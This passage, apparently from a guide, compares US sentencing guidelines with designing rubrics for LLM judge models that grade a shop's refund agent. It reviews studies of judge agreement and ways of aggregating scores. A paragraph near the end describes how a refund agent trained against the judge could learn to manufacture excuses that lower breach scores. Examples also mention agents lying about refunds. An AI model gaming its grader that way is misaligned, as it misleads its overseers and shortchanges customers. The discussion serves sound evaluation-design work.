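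Defenders of the guidelines could reply that the Commission had accounted for differences between offenders by building many of them into the offence levels and letting judges depart in unusual cases. Even some who found sentences too uniform blamed mandatory minimums and appeal rulings that restricted departures, rather than the guidelines themselves.

Covey also replies that accuracy depends on who decides which differences matter. If Congress believes that every bank robber deserves ten years, then in its view a judge who gives one robber six years because he stole little has made an error, and the standard that allowed the sentence is inaccurate.

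This reply is strong when the author of a rule considered a difference and chose to ignore it, but weak when the author never thought about it. Congress may reasonably decide that a robber's family ties should not shorten his sentence, but no theory of punishment explains why the weight of the sugar cube that carries a dose of LSD should add years to a dealer's.

### The 100-to-1 cocaine ratio

Congress considered the difference between crack and powder cocaine and still wrote a rule that was hard to defend. In 1986 it set a five-year mandatory minimum for 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder, and a ten-year minimum for 50 grams of crack or 5,000 grams of powder. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), Congress apparently believed that crack, then a fairly new drug, was significantly more dangerous. The Sentencing Commission usually started from past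 sentencing practice, but for cocaine it extended this 100-to-1 ratio to the full range of quantities.

Crack and powder cocaine have the same active ingredient, but smoking crack delivers it faster, for a shorter and more intense high. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the sentencing ratio between them made crack sentences three to six times longer than powder sentences for equal amounts.

The guidelines treated one gram of crack like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and judges could apply this rule with perfect consistency. Two judges who each sentenced someone for 50 grams of crack would start from the same offence level, and a study that matched cases by drug and weight would find no disparity. The disparity was between people sentenced for 50 grams of crack and people sentenced for 50 grams of powder. Measuring agreement between judges could not show whether this disparity was unwarranted,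 because that depends on how much more harm crack does. A somewhat longer sentence for crack might be defensible, but a hundredfold difference in weight needs a much stronger justification.

Derrick Kimbrough pleaded guilty to crack, powder cocaine and firearm offences that carried a minimum sentence of 15 years. His guideline range began at 19 years, but the trial judge thought the crack guideline disproportionate and imposed the 15-year minimum. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Cocaine Sentencing Disparity* explains that the ruling allows a judge to go below the range after concluding that the crack-to-powder ratio is greater than necessary or may foster unwarranted disparity. In *Spears v. United States* (2009), the Court confirmed that disagreement with the ratio is reason enough, even if nothing about the case is unusual.

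This remedy reached only defendants whose judges objected to the ratio, so it could correct one disparity while adding another between judges. Changing the rule avoids that problem. The Commission lowered its crack offence levels in 2007, and in 2010 Congress cut the ratio to about 18 to 1, partly by raising the ten-year crack threshold to 280 grams. Most people sentenced for crack were Black. The Justice Roundtable's *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018), an advocacy fact sheet, credits easing the ratio with helping to narrow the gap between Black and white defendants' average sentences. Other policies changed in the same years, so it is uncertain how much easing the ratio contributed.

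### Will a model soften a bad rule?

The judge in Kimbrough's case noticed that the rule produced a bad result and said so. A rubric author should not count on a language model to do the same. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones* reports that precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy, which had swayed the human judges at the margins, did not. Ignoring sympathy may be a virtue in a judge, but the same tendency could lead a model to enforce a poorly drafted criterion to the letter.

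Newer models show a similar leaning when they are wrong. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries for *JusticeAxis*. For each case, lawyers wrote the court's judgment, a version that applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and a version that argued from unsupported grounds. The researchers then checked which of the three outcomes each model's judgment was closest to in 128 test cases.

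The outcomes from four commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, were closest to the court's in 84 to 94 percent of cases. Of their 53 misses, 39 were closest to the rigid version. Three open-weight models missed far more often, and 125 of their 185 misses were closest to the unsupported version. The commercial figures are based on only 8 to 20 misses per model, and the comparison covers outcomes, not reasoning. These figures are still a reason to test a strong judge model on cases where the rubric's wording and purpose diverge.

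### Clearer clauses raised agreement but not accuracy

When judges disagree about a clause, the obvious response is to rewrite it. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether this also brings the judges' ratings closer to people's. They used three public datasets with human ratings: SummEval (news summaries), HealthBench (medical conversations), and USR Topical-Chat (dialogue).

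The study used 75 separate clauses. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split two of the rubrics into clauses, and HealthBench already had 34 separate criteria. Five judge models from three companies applied the clauses to a fifth of the items. The editor then rewrote the 23 clauses on which the judges disagreed most. It saw the disputed items and the judges' reasons but no human ratings, and it added examples of a clear pass and a clear fail where the data contained them. As a control, it rewrote 23 of the remaining clauses, chosen at random, in the same way.

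All five judges scored the remaining items under six versions of each rubric, which took 129,770 requests. Han and Kim had chosen their main comparisons in advance and would count a change in Krippendorff's alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95 percent interval excluded zero.

| Dataset | Change in alpha from the original rubric | Difference in alpha from the control edits | Change in agreement with humans |
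|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, the judges clearly agreed more after the edits. The control edits had almost no effect on alpha, so it mattered which clauses the editor rewrote. Agreement with the experts did not detectably change. (The measure there is Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters rank the same items and is 1 when the rankings match.)

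The other two datasets showed no statistically significant effect. The apparent fall in human agreement on HealthBench is not significant after correcting for nine tests. The edits there affected only 15 percent of the scored items and changed wording without adding examples, which may explain why they had so little effect.

Han and Kim did not test whether the two rubrics were equivalent, so a small gain or loss in accuracy remains possible. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, and may have been unusually likely to interpret its wording the same way. The study is still evidence against treating a higher alpha as proof of a better rubric. The control edits, which barely changed alpha, led to higher agreement with humans than the targeted edits in all three datasets, although each difference could be due to chance.

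The likely reason is that a dispute between judges shows a clause has more than one reading, but not which one the experts intended, so the editor had to choose without knowing.

### Why judges agree with each other more than with people

Language models learn from overlapping data, so they may share habits that people do not. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, with human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Three people had rated every answer. The table shows average correlations between pairs of raters.

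| Quality rated | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, models agreed with each other about as well as people did, but they agreed much less with people. Most of that gap disappeared for task quality, which measures whether an answer met constraints that a rater can check. This favours criteria about verifiable facts, provided those facts are the ones that matter.

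Adding more judges helps less than it seems. If every judge correlates equally with every other judge (r_JJ) and with a person (r_JH), the average of k judges correlates with that person at

r_JH × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r_JJ))

For linguistic acceptability, five judges reach 0.30, and an unlimited number of similar judges would reach 0.35, just below the 0.36 that one other person reaches. Averaging removes the judges' separate errors but not the ones they share. For task quality, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.57, above one person's 0.47.

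An auditor can easily hide this gap by accident. The average of several raters is less noisy than a single rater, so a model compared with the average has an easier target than a person compared with one other person. On task quality, switching from single raters to the average was enough by itself to raise the models' correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, above the human figure. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore hold one person out and score both that person and the model against the others.

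More recent models also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, which return probabilities over the permitted answers and write no explanation. On all seven test sets with mostly ordered scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On 84 of the most confident errors by a decision model called Jev, three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96 percent of their verdicts, compared with about 50 percent expected if the errors were independent.

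One possible cause is that human raters know conventions that the rubric leaves out. For essays by English learners, human raters put 36.3 percent of their ratings in the top two levels, while Jev and the three LLM judges put no more than 4.2 percent there. The raters may have had a more generous standard for a learner's "4".

Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory, and one result counts against it. Given the same criteria, Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, matched the essay labels 51.0 percent of the time in its best setup, about as often as human raters matched one another (51.4 percent). Missing conventions cannot be the full explanation if one model did this well without them. The researchers suggest adding sample essays for each level, or giving the criteria alone to untrained people. If those people also scored the essays too low, the rubric would be the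 more likely cause.

### Neighbouring criteria and the numbers on the scale

The score can also depend on features of the rubric that should not affect it, such as the presence of other criteria. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this "rubric interference" and tests for it in four ways: judging a criterion alone and then in a list, enlarging a list, reordering it, and adding irrelevant criteria.

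Qwen3-32B judged medical conversations against up to ten criteria each, taking the criteria both one at a time and together in a list. The two verdicts matched for 89 percent of criteria, but all the verdicts matched in only 36 percent of conversations. Random variation cannot explain the mismatches, since the models repeated their verdicts at least 98 percent of the time when nothing changed. The paper's remedy is to train a model to give the same verdicts in a list as it gives when judging each criterion alone. This raised the share of fully consistent cases from 22 to 59 percent for a smaller model on scientific questions, but did not help Qwen3-32B on the medical conversations.

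Sending each criterion in a separate request, as Autorubric does, avoids the problem but costs more, and it does not make the verdicts correct. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their judges both ways, and in each case the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels.

The direction of the scale matters too. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers on each scale and kept the descriptions, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". They converted the new scores back by subtracting each from the sum of the scale's lowest and highest scores. If a judge follows the descriptions, the converted scores should match the originals. To account for variation between identical runs, the researchers subtracted the agreement between original and converted scores from the agreement between two runs on the normal scale.

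Reversing the scale reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and in 30 the loss exceeded the researchers' threshold of 2 percentage points. On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B agreed with itself 97.7 percent of the time on the normal scale but only 80.8 percent after reversal, while GPT-5.4 fell from 86.2 to 81.9 percent. Comparing only the rates after reversal would hide the fact that Gemma's loss was about four times as large as GPT-5.4's.

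The refund scale gives high numbers to bad conduct, while most quality scales give them to good conduct. The shop can grade again with the scale reversed, subtract each new score from 4, and see which transcripts' scores change. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the scores from the two directions and report that this did not compromise agreement with human ratings. Averaging reduces the effect of an arbitrary choice of numbers but requires another grading run.

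### How to draft and test a criterion

A criterion needs a purpose before it needs precise wording. Osler (2008), in *Policy, Discretion and Congress's Sentencing Acid Trip*, complained that federal sentencing policy combined 31 directives with a strong demand for uniformity. He argued that without a clear goal, uniform sentences are as likely to be wrong as right. The shop should first write down what each score is for. A score of 3, for example, might mean conduct serious enough to suspend the agent's power to pay refunds. The shop can then work through five steps.

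1. Split criteria that ask more than one question. The description of score 3 covers wrong refunds, wrong refusals and missing approvals. A judge should answer separately whether the amount exceeded $100, whether the policy allowed the decision and whether a human approved it. How those answers combine into a score is a separate choice. Splitting has limits: Han and Kim found that merely presenting the SummEval rubric as a list of smaller criteria lowered alpha from 0.577 to 0.556.

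2. Define the terms that decide cases, and phrase each question so that "yes" has an obvious meaning. The owner of the refund policy might define a fault report as any statement that the item fails to do what the shop sold it to do. "Never really worked" would then count. Negative criteria need particular care. One HealthBench criterion passes a reply only if it asks no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply failed this test and then marked the criterion as met.

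3. Add examples from both sides of the line. Earlier research that Han and Kim summarise found that representative examples and added context tend to bring automated graders closer to human ones, while greater complexity does the reverse. The people who own the policy should choose the examples and decide the answers. A model can draft them, but it has no special knowledge of what those people meant.

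4. State what the rubric leaves out, and why. The shop might decide that the agent's politeness and the customer's past spending should never affect the score. It should list these as deliberate omissions and tell the judge to flag any other fact that seems important but has no place in the rubric. This separates the facts that the author rejected from those that the author forgot, which become more dangerous once a model trains against the rubric.

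5. Test the wording against expert labels. At least two experts should label each transcript without seeing the models' scores. The sample should include cases where the wording and the purpose conflict, such as a large refund that a human properly approved.

### One hundred refund transcripts

Suppose the shop's experts have labelled each of 100 transcripts as a serious breach or not. Two judge models label the same transcripts under two criteria. One is vague ("The agent handled the refund in a seriously improper way"), and the other is a rigid dollar limit ("The agent paid out more than $100").

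| Result | Vague criterion | Dollar limit |
|---|---|---|
| Judges agree | 70 | 98 |
| Each judge is right | 80 | 75 |
| Both are right | 65 | 74 |
| Only one is right | 30 | 2 |
| Both are wrong | 5 | 24 |

The last three rows follow from the first two. With only two possible labels, exactly one judge is right whenever the two disagree. Under the vague criterion they disagree on 30 transcripts, and since they are equally accurate, each is right alone on 15. Each judge is right on 80 in total, so both are right on 80 − 15 = 65, and both are wrong on the remaining 5. The same arithmetic gives 24 transcripts on which both are wrong under the dollar limit.

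If the shop has a person decide every transcript on which the judges disagree, and that person is always right, the vague criterion ends with 95 correct labels after 30 reviews and the dollar limit with 76 after 2. Spending the other 28 reviews on randomly chosen transcripts would raise the dollar limit's total only to about 83, because those reviews would find only about 7 of the 24 shared errors. The dollar limit has removed most of the disagreement that reviewers could have used to find errors.

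Reading the 24 errors shows how to repair the rule. Perhaps 14 are refunds above $100 that the policy allowed and a human approved, and 10 are smaller payments that the agent lied about. An exception for properly approved refunds fixes the 14 and still leaves little to interpret. Catching the other 10 requires a separate question about whether the agent misled anyone, which brings back some judgment. The judges may then disagree more often, but they will be answering a question the shop cares about.

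The drop from 80 to 75 is too small, in a sample of 100, to show that the dollar limit made the judge less accurate. Suppose that, after the change, the judge got 20 transcripts wrong that it had got right before, and 15 right that it had got wrong. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. But the rise in agreement from 70 to 98 is no reason to think that accuracy improved. The shop should test the repaired criterion on new transcripts, because it wrote the exception to fit these 100.

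## Choosing how binding the rubric is

Even with a well-tested rubric, the shop has to decide what a judge model may do when the rubric's score looks wrong for the transcript. Sentencing systems have answered the same question with three kinds of guidelines. Judges must follow mandatory guidelines, and they must follow presumptive ones unless they can state an accepted reason for departing. They only have to consider advisory guidelines, which many states call voluntary.

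Lawyers use these labels loosely. They usually call the federal guidelines of 1987–2005 mandatory, but under the definitions above those guidelines were presumptive, because judges could depart from them when a case had a feature the Sentencing Commission had not adequately considered.

### Why the federal guidelines became advisory

The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory to protect the right to a jury, without finding that binding rules had produced bad sentences. Edwards, Rushin and Colquitt (2019), in *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*, trace the reasoning through *Blakely v. Washington*, a 2004 case about one state's guidelines. Ralph Blakely pleaded guilty to kidnapping his estranged wife. The statute allowed ten years, but on the facts he had admitted, the guidelines allowed at most 53 months. The judge found that Blakely had acted with "deliberate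 cruelty" and imposed 90 months. The Supreme Court held that only a jury, or the defendant's own admission, could establish a fact that raised the maximum in this way.

*Booker* applied the same reasoning to the federal guidelines in 2005. The Court could have kept them binding and asked juries to find the aggravating facts, as the justices who dissented from the remedy wanted, but a majority struck out the part of the statute that made the guidelines binding. States could choose to fix one sentence for each charge, make their guidelines voluntary, or keep presumptive guidelines and put the aggravating facts to a jury.

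A refund agent has no right to a jury, so *Booker* gives the shop no reason to prefer an advisory rubric. The later cases are more useful because they explain how judges should use a range that no longer binds them.

In *Rita v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court allowed appeal courts to presume that a sentence within a correctly calculated range is reasonable. Trial judges may not start from that presumption, but a judge who follows the range can often explain the sentence briefly. *Gall v. United States* (2007) dealt with departures from the range. Brian Gall had sold ecstasy as a student, then voluntarily left the conspiracy and built a law-abiding life. His range was 30–37 months in prison, but the trial judge gave him probation. The appeal court required extraordinary circumstances for so large a departure, and the Supreme Court rejected that test. Appeal courts must defer to the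 trial judge equally whether a sentence falls inside or outside the range. The judge must still calculate the range correctly first, and needs a stronger justification for a large departure than for a small one.

Advisory guidelines still influence sentences, which is why the Supreme Court, in *Peugh v. United States* (2013), barred judges from using guidelines that had become harsher since the crime. Unlike a language model told to "consider the following criteria", a federal judge under advisory guidelines has to work out the range, hear both sides and give reasons that another court can review.

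### Why the Commission removed most listed departures

After *Booker*, federal judges worked in three steps. They calculated the range, considered the grounds for departure listed in the Guidelines Manual, and then considered a broader set of factors that Congress put in the statute. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) explains an amendment that removed the second step, effective 1 November 2025. The amendment deleted most of the listed grounds and kept a few provisions in another form, such as the one for defendants who help prosecutors.

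The U.S. Sentencing Commission's reason was that judges had largely stopped using the list. Over two decades, they had steadily moved from the listed grounds to the statute, which lets them consider a wider range of information about the defendant. A court rule required judges to warn the parties before departing on a listed ground that nobody had raised. In *Irizarry v. United States* (2008), the Supreme Court held that judges need not give this warning when they rely on the statute. According to the Commission, that ruling added to the shift away from listed departures.

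A rubric author can easily create the same pair of routes. Suppose a judge model may depart from the proposed score for one of six listed reasons, each of which requires a quotation from the transcript, or for "other", which requires nothing. The model may soon stop citing the six reasons. Nobody has shown that language models tend to take the easier route, as human judges did, but the author can avoid the problem by requiring a quotation for every reason, including "other".

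### Voluntary and presumptive guidelines in Alabama

Alabama offers the comparison group that *Booker* did not, because it introduced guidelines in stages and for only some offences:

| Offences | Before October 2006 | October 2006 to October 2013 | From October 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent drug and property offences | None | Voluntary | Presumptive |
| Offences against the person, and burglary | None | Voluntary | Voluntary |
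| Other offences | None | None | None |

The state uses a worksheet instead of a grid. The worksheet adds points for factors such as earlier convictions, a weapon or an injury to the victim, and converts the total into a recommended sentencing range. Under the voluntary system, judges had to state on the record that they had considered the worksheet. They could then ignore the recommendation, and generally nobody could appeal on that ground. Under the presumptive system, judges needed an aggravating or mitigating circumstance to depart from the range.

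Edwards and colleagues analysed 221,934 sentences by 355 judges from 2002 to 2015. One of the three, Joseph Colquitt, chaired the Alabama Sentencing Commission, which supplied the data. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in sentences under the new rules) − (change in sentences for comparison offences)

The subtraction removes any trend that affected all offences equally.

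| Outcome | Effect of voluntary guidelines | Effect of presumptive guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Average total sentence | 7–8 months shorter | 24–26 months shorter |
| Average confinement imposed, with controls | 2–4 months shorter, but uncertain | 7–8 months shorter |
| Gap between the toughest and most lenient quarters of judges | No significant change | About 10 months narrower |

The total sentence includes time an offender serves only if they break the conditions of release, so the second row is closer to actual time in prison.

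The control group matters in the last row. For offences whose guidelines became presumptive in 2013, the toughest quarter of judges gave average sentences of 101 months before the change and 64 months after it. The most lenient quarter's average fell from 64 months to 56, so the raw gap narrowed from 37 months to 8. But the toughest judges' sentences for the control group, offences the change didn't affect, also fell, by about 14 months, so something other than the new rules explains part of the narrowing.

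When judges are ranked by severity, voluntary guidelines changed sentences mainly among the middle half. Sentences from the toughest and most lenient quarters did not change significantly. Presumptive guidelines affected sentences in all four quarters, with the largest change among the toughest judges.

The paper's abstract says both kinds of guideline reduced differences between judges, but the paper's estimates support that only for presumptive ones. A 2006 study by John Pfaff, a law professor, provides better evidence for voluntary guidelines. As Edwards and colleagues summarise it, voluntary guidelines reduced the variation in sentence length by up to 35 percent for violent crimes and 21 percent for property crimes, compared with states without guidelines. Binding guidelines reduced it by about 57 and 54 percent. On these figures, the reduction from voluntary guidelines was between two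 fifths and three fifths of the reduction from binding ones.

The two studies are compatible because Pfaff measured variation among all sentences, while the Alabama estimate compares the judges at the two extremes. Many ordinary judges could follow voluntary guidelines while the outliers ignore them. Each study has a weakness. States that adopt guidelines may differ from other states in ways that Pfaff could not measure, and Alabama made its guidelines presumptive only for less serious crimes. Edwards and colleagues, who could not follow cases from arrest onwards, found no sign that prosecutors had changed their charges to avoid the new rules.

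Alabama's guidelines also shortened sentences, which the state had wanted because its prisons were overcrowded. Average federal sentences became longer after the federal guidelines took effect. Binding rules can pull decisions towards whatever level the rule-makers chose, so anyone who makes a rubric more binding should check the average score as well as the spread.

The Alabama results suggest that an advisory rubric may fail to influence the judge model that most needs it. This is only a guess for language models, because Alabama's judges face elections and may hold firm beliefs about punishment, while a model's unusual scores have other causes. The shop can test this by having its three judge models score the same transcripts twice, first with the rubric as advice and then as a rule. Judge C's results matter most because its average of 2.1 is well above the others.

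### Fixed sums and overall scores

For an automated grader, the choice of how binding to make the rubric often comes down to who combines the criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compare two methods. In explicit aggregation, a judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a fixed formula does the rest:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

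Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the question, the answer and all the weighted criteria, and sets one score itself:

score = f(question, answer, all criteria with their weights)

The function f is the judge model. Explicit aggregation resembles mandatory sentencing guidelines, since the judge model cannot change the total once it has answered the separate questions, while implicit aggregation resembles advisory guidelines.

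The team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with each kind of score. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and training reinforced the better ones. Two other models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, wrote the rubrics. The first version of the paper gives these results for the trained models on HealthBench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions:

| Score used in training | HealthBench (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
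|---|---|---|
| Overall score without a rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Explicit, rubrics by o3-mini | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Explicit, rubrics by GPT-4o | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Implicit, rubrics by o3-mini | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Implicit, rubrics by GPT-4o | 31.9 | 36.6 |

Implicit aggregation did better in all four comparisons, by about 2 to 6 percentage points. The science results varied between runs, with standard deviations of 2 to 5 points.

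A fixed sum can give a high score to an answer with a serious mistake. One of the medical rubrics, about a patient with dangerously acidic blood, has seven criteria. The default weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.8 for avoiding a known pitfall, and the seven weights in this rubric add up to 5.2. An answer that meets every criterion except the essential one about the safe dose scores (5.2 − 1.0) / 5.2, or 0.81. A doctor might well fail an answer that recommends a dangerous dose, and a judge that sets the overall score can do the same.

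Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a judge balances criteria better than fixed weights do, although fixed weights offer more transparency and control. But their experiment also changed how the judge graded. It answered yes or no on each criterion separately when the weights were fixed, but read all the criteria together and chose a rating from 1 to 10 when it did the weighting itself. The finer scale, or seeing all the criteria together, could explain some of the gain.

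Later work gives some support to that doubt. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only the formula. They tried four formulas, two of which grouped the criteria into a tree. Accuracy at picking the better of two answers stayed between 72.2 and 73.2 percent with one judge model and between 71.3 and 73.3 percent with another. The choice of weights therefore seems to matter much less than the verdicts. The study compared only fixed formulas, so implicit aggregation may still have an advantage.

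A fixed formula also controls less than it appears to. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's "reward gain" as

gain = (average score when the answer truly meets the criterion) − (average score when it does not)

A criterion's influence on the average score is its weight multiplied by its gain, which is the judge model's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. Suppose the model can always tell correctly whether a refund exceeds $100, but detects only 60 percent of the cases in which the agent misled someone and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the rest. The gains are 1.0 and 0.5, so with equal weights the refund criterion has twice as much influence as the honesty criterion.

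When Fan and colleagues rescaled each criterion to equalise the gains, with the correct labels available and Mistral-7B as the judge, the results mostly got worse. With the judge's raw scores, the share of answer groups in the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 percent on another, partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors. Limiting how far any single criterion could separate two answers worked better. A rubric author who wants honesty to count for more may therefore achieve little by raising its weight, and should first try to make the judge better at detecting lies.

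### Does the judge err towards rigidity or invention?

A designer who knows what kind of mistake a judge model tends to make can decide whether to bind it more tightly. Tu and colleagues measure this in JusticeAxis, their set of criminal cases, by comparing a model's rigid misses with its ungrounded ones, meaning those closest to the version based on unsupported grounds:

direction = (rigid misses − ungrounded misses) / all misses

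The score runs from −1, where every miss is ungrounded, to +1, where every miss is rigid. The four commercial models scored between +0.17 and +0.75, and the three open-weight models between −0.30 and −0.38. The commercial figures are imprecise. GPT-5.6's +0.75, for example, is based on only eight misses and has a margin of error of 0.45.

The more useful comparison for a designer holds the model constant. Tu and colleagues ran the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B on the same 128 cases with several kinds of added structure:

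| Set-up | Rigid misses | Ungrounded misses | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 19 | 39 | −0.34 |
| Prompt to reason from the statute and facts to the outcome | 23 | 18 | +0.12 |
| Agent that searches the legal materials | 23 | 2 | +0.84 |
| Separate agents for the elements of the offence | 19 | 4 | +0.65 |
| JusticeAgent, the team's own system | 12 | 7 | +0.26 |

Tying the model to the legal materials removed most of the ungrounded mistakes but none of the rigid ones. JusticeAgent also establishes each element of the offence separately, but then gives the judge lessons from comparable cases about when circumstances should affect the outcome. When those lessons were removed, a larger share of its mistakes were rigid, and removing the structured fact-finding instead made a larger share ungrounded. Its lead over the other structured systems is small enough to be due to chance.

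The shop can use the same measure. For each test transcript, its experts record the correct score, the score a literal reading would give, and a score someone might reach by assuming facts not in the record. If a judge model gets 20 transcripts wrong, 15 toward the literal score and 5 toward the other, the measure is +0.5. Stricter instructions would probably make this judge worse, and it needs better exceptions or permission to depart from the rubric. At −0.5, the shop should restrict the judge to facts it can quote.

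### An override that requires a reason

A presumptive rubric lets the judge override the proposed score by giving a reason that someone else can check. Suppose a customer with a receipt asks for a refund on a coat 20 days after delivery, and the agent refuses. The coat cost $95 and delivery cost $12. The refusal looks wrong because the written policy allows refunds within 30 days, but the policy does not specify whether delivery charges count towards the $100 threshold, so the rubric gives a range of 2 to 3.

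The judge may choose 2 or 3 with an ordinary explanation. In this transcript, though, the customer also mentions having given the coat to a cousin who has moved abroad. The policy's authors never wrote that customers must return the goods, presumably because it seemed too obvious. The judge gives a score of 0 and completes an override record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed range | 2–3 |
| Score given | 0 |
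| Evidence | The customer's message about giving the coat away |
| Reason | The customer cannot return the coat, and the policy does not cover this |

A reviewer checks that the message is in the transcript, that the shop did not deliberately exclude this consideration, and that the same reason would justify a 0 for any other customer. Following *Gall*, the shop could scrutinize larger overrides more closely, for example by requiring a second reviewer for any override of two points or more.

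The written reason may not be what caused the score, since models can produce plausible explanations afterwards. To check, the shop can delete the message about the cousin and run the judge again several times. If the score returns to 2 or 3, the message probably mattered. If it stays at 0, something else produced the override, and the reviewer should reject the stated reason.

Reviewers also need to see some scores that stayed within the range. *Rita* lets appeal courts presume that sentences within the range are reasonable, which saves them work. But a shop that reviews only overrides will miss the transcripts where the automated judge should have departed from the range and didn't. Strong models may make this mistake often if their tendency towards rigid outcomes in criminal cases carries over to refunds.

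### Reading override rates of 4 and 35 percent

Suppose a judge model scores 1,000 transcripts in a month. Reviewers check every override and a random 100 of the remaining scores.

At an override rate of 4 percent, they check 40 overrides and uphold 34. If they find one missed exception in the random sample, the other 960 scores probably contain about 10 missed exceptions, and the judge has caught roughly three quarters of the cases that needed an override. One case is weak evidence, though, and the true number could be as high as 50. If they find 12 missed exceptions, the estimate rises to about 115, and the judge has caught fewer than a quarter. A low override rate can therefore occur either because the rubric fits the cases or because the judge follows a bad rubric too closely.

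At a 35 percent override rate, the reviewers have 350 overrides to check, which takes about 29 hours at five minutes each. If they uphold 300, the rubric needs fixing. If 240 of those cite the same courier strike, which delayed customers' returns, one new clause about the strike would cut the rate to 11 percent. If the reviewers uphold only 60, the judge is usually leaving the range without good reason, and the shop should narrow the permitted reasons or stop that model from overriding.

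The rate should also be calculated separately for each judge model. Three judges with rates of 5, 10 and 90 percent average 35 percent, but only one of them has a problem. After *Booker*, the Boston judges differed widely in how often they sentenced below the guideline range, so a single figure for the courthouse would have hidden the differences between them.

### Which option suits which grader

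The shop can make some parts of the rubric more binding than others. A program can check the records to see whether a refund exceeded $100 and whether a human approved it. A judge model would add nothing useful, so those criteria can be mandatory. But whether the agent misled a customer depends on context, and a fixed formula would probably miss many lies.

An advisory rubric suits new kinds of cases. When the shop launches a new product or a new agent, its staff have seen too few transcripts to know which exceptions will matter. If the rubric is advisory, the judge can depart from it in cases the staff didn't foresee, and the staff can collect the judge's reasons. Alabama also began with voluntary guidelines, which its commission drew up after studying about five years of past sentences. They took effect in 2006, and the legislature made some of them presumptive seven years later.

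High stakes are a reason both to bind a grader and to leave it discretion, because a person facing a serious consequence has a claim to consistent treatment and to individual attention. Alabama bound its judges for less serious offences but not for the most violent ones. Edwards and colleagues suggest that policymakers most want sentences tailored to the individual for the gravest crimes. For a grader, a presumptive rubric with human review is the better compromise if somebody has time to do the reviews. If nobody does, the grader's written reasons add little protection, and the organisation running it should choose between a fixed formula and an advisory rubric based on its own tests.

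A weak judge model generally needs more structure, but the evidence on how much it benefits is uneven. When Gunjal and colleagues gave judges a rubric instead of just an instruction to rate the answer, the model trained against the smallest judge scored 26.7 percent on HealthBench, up from 22.0 percent. With two larger judges from the same family, the gain was less than one point. A judge's measured mistakes are a safer guide than its size to how much structure it needs.

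Optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training rewards a model for higher scores from the grader, is a reason to restrict lenient overrides. Once the refund agent trains against the judge, it can learn to produce any reason that reliably lowers a breach score. For example, it might start asking customers whether they still have the item, because some answers would excuse a refusal. During training, the shop could let the judge override towards a harsher score but send every proposed lenient override to a person. Some decisions would be penalised unfairly until the person checked them, but the agent would not get an immediate reward for producing an excuse for a breach.

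## Tracing discretion that moves to other stages

Even when rules tightly constrain a judge model, someone still chooses which transcripts it grades, what evidence it reads and how much each criterion counts. Legal scholars would expect those choices to matter more when the model has less freedom. They call it displacement of discretion when choice moves from a constrained decision-maker to someone earlier or later in the process.

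### Why binding judges can empower prosecutors

Critics of sentencing guidelines argued that they shifted discretion from judges to prosecutors. A prosecutor picks the charges, and in plea negotiations can drop or reduce them, recommend a sentence, or agree a version of the facts with the defence. When judges could impose any sentence within a wide statutory range, they could offset a charge they thought too harsh or too lenient. Binding guidelines took away most of that freedom, so the charge and the agreed facts largely determined the sentence. Stephanos Bibas, a law professor, compared the system to a toothpaste tube, in which the discretion that reformers squeeze away from judges moves to prosecutors.

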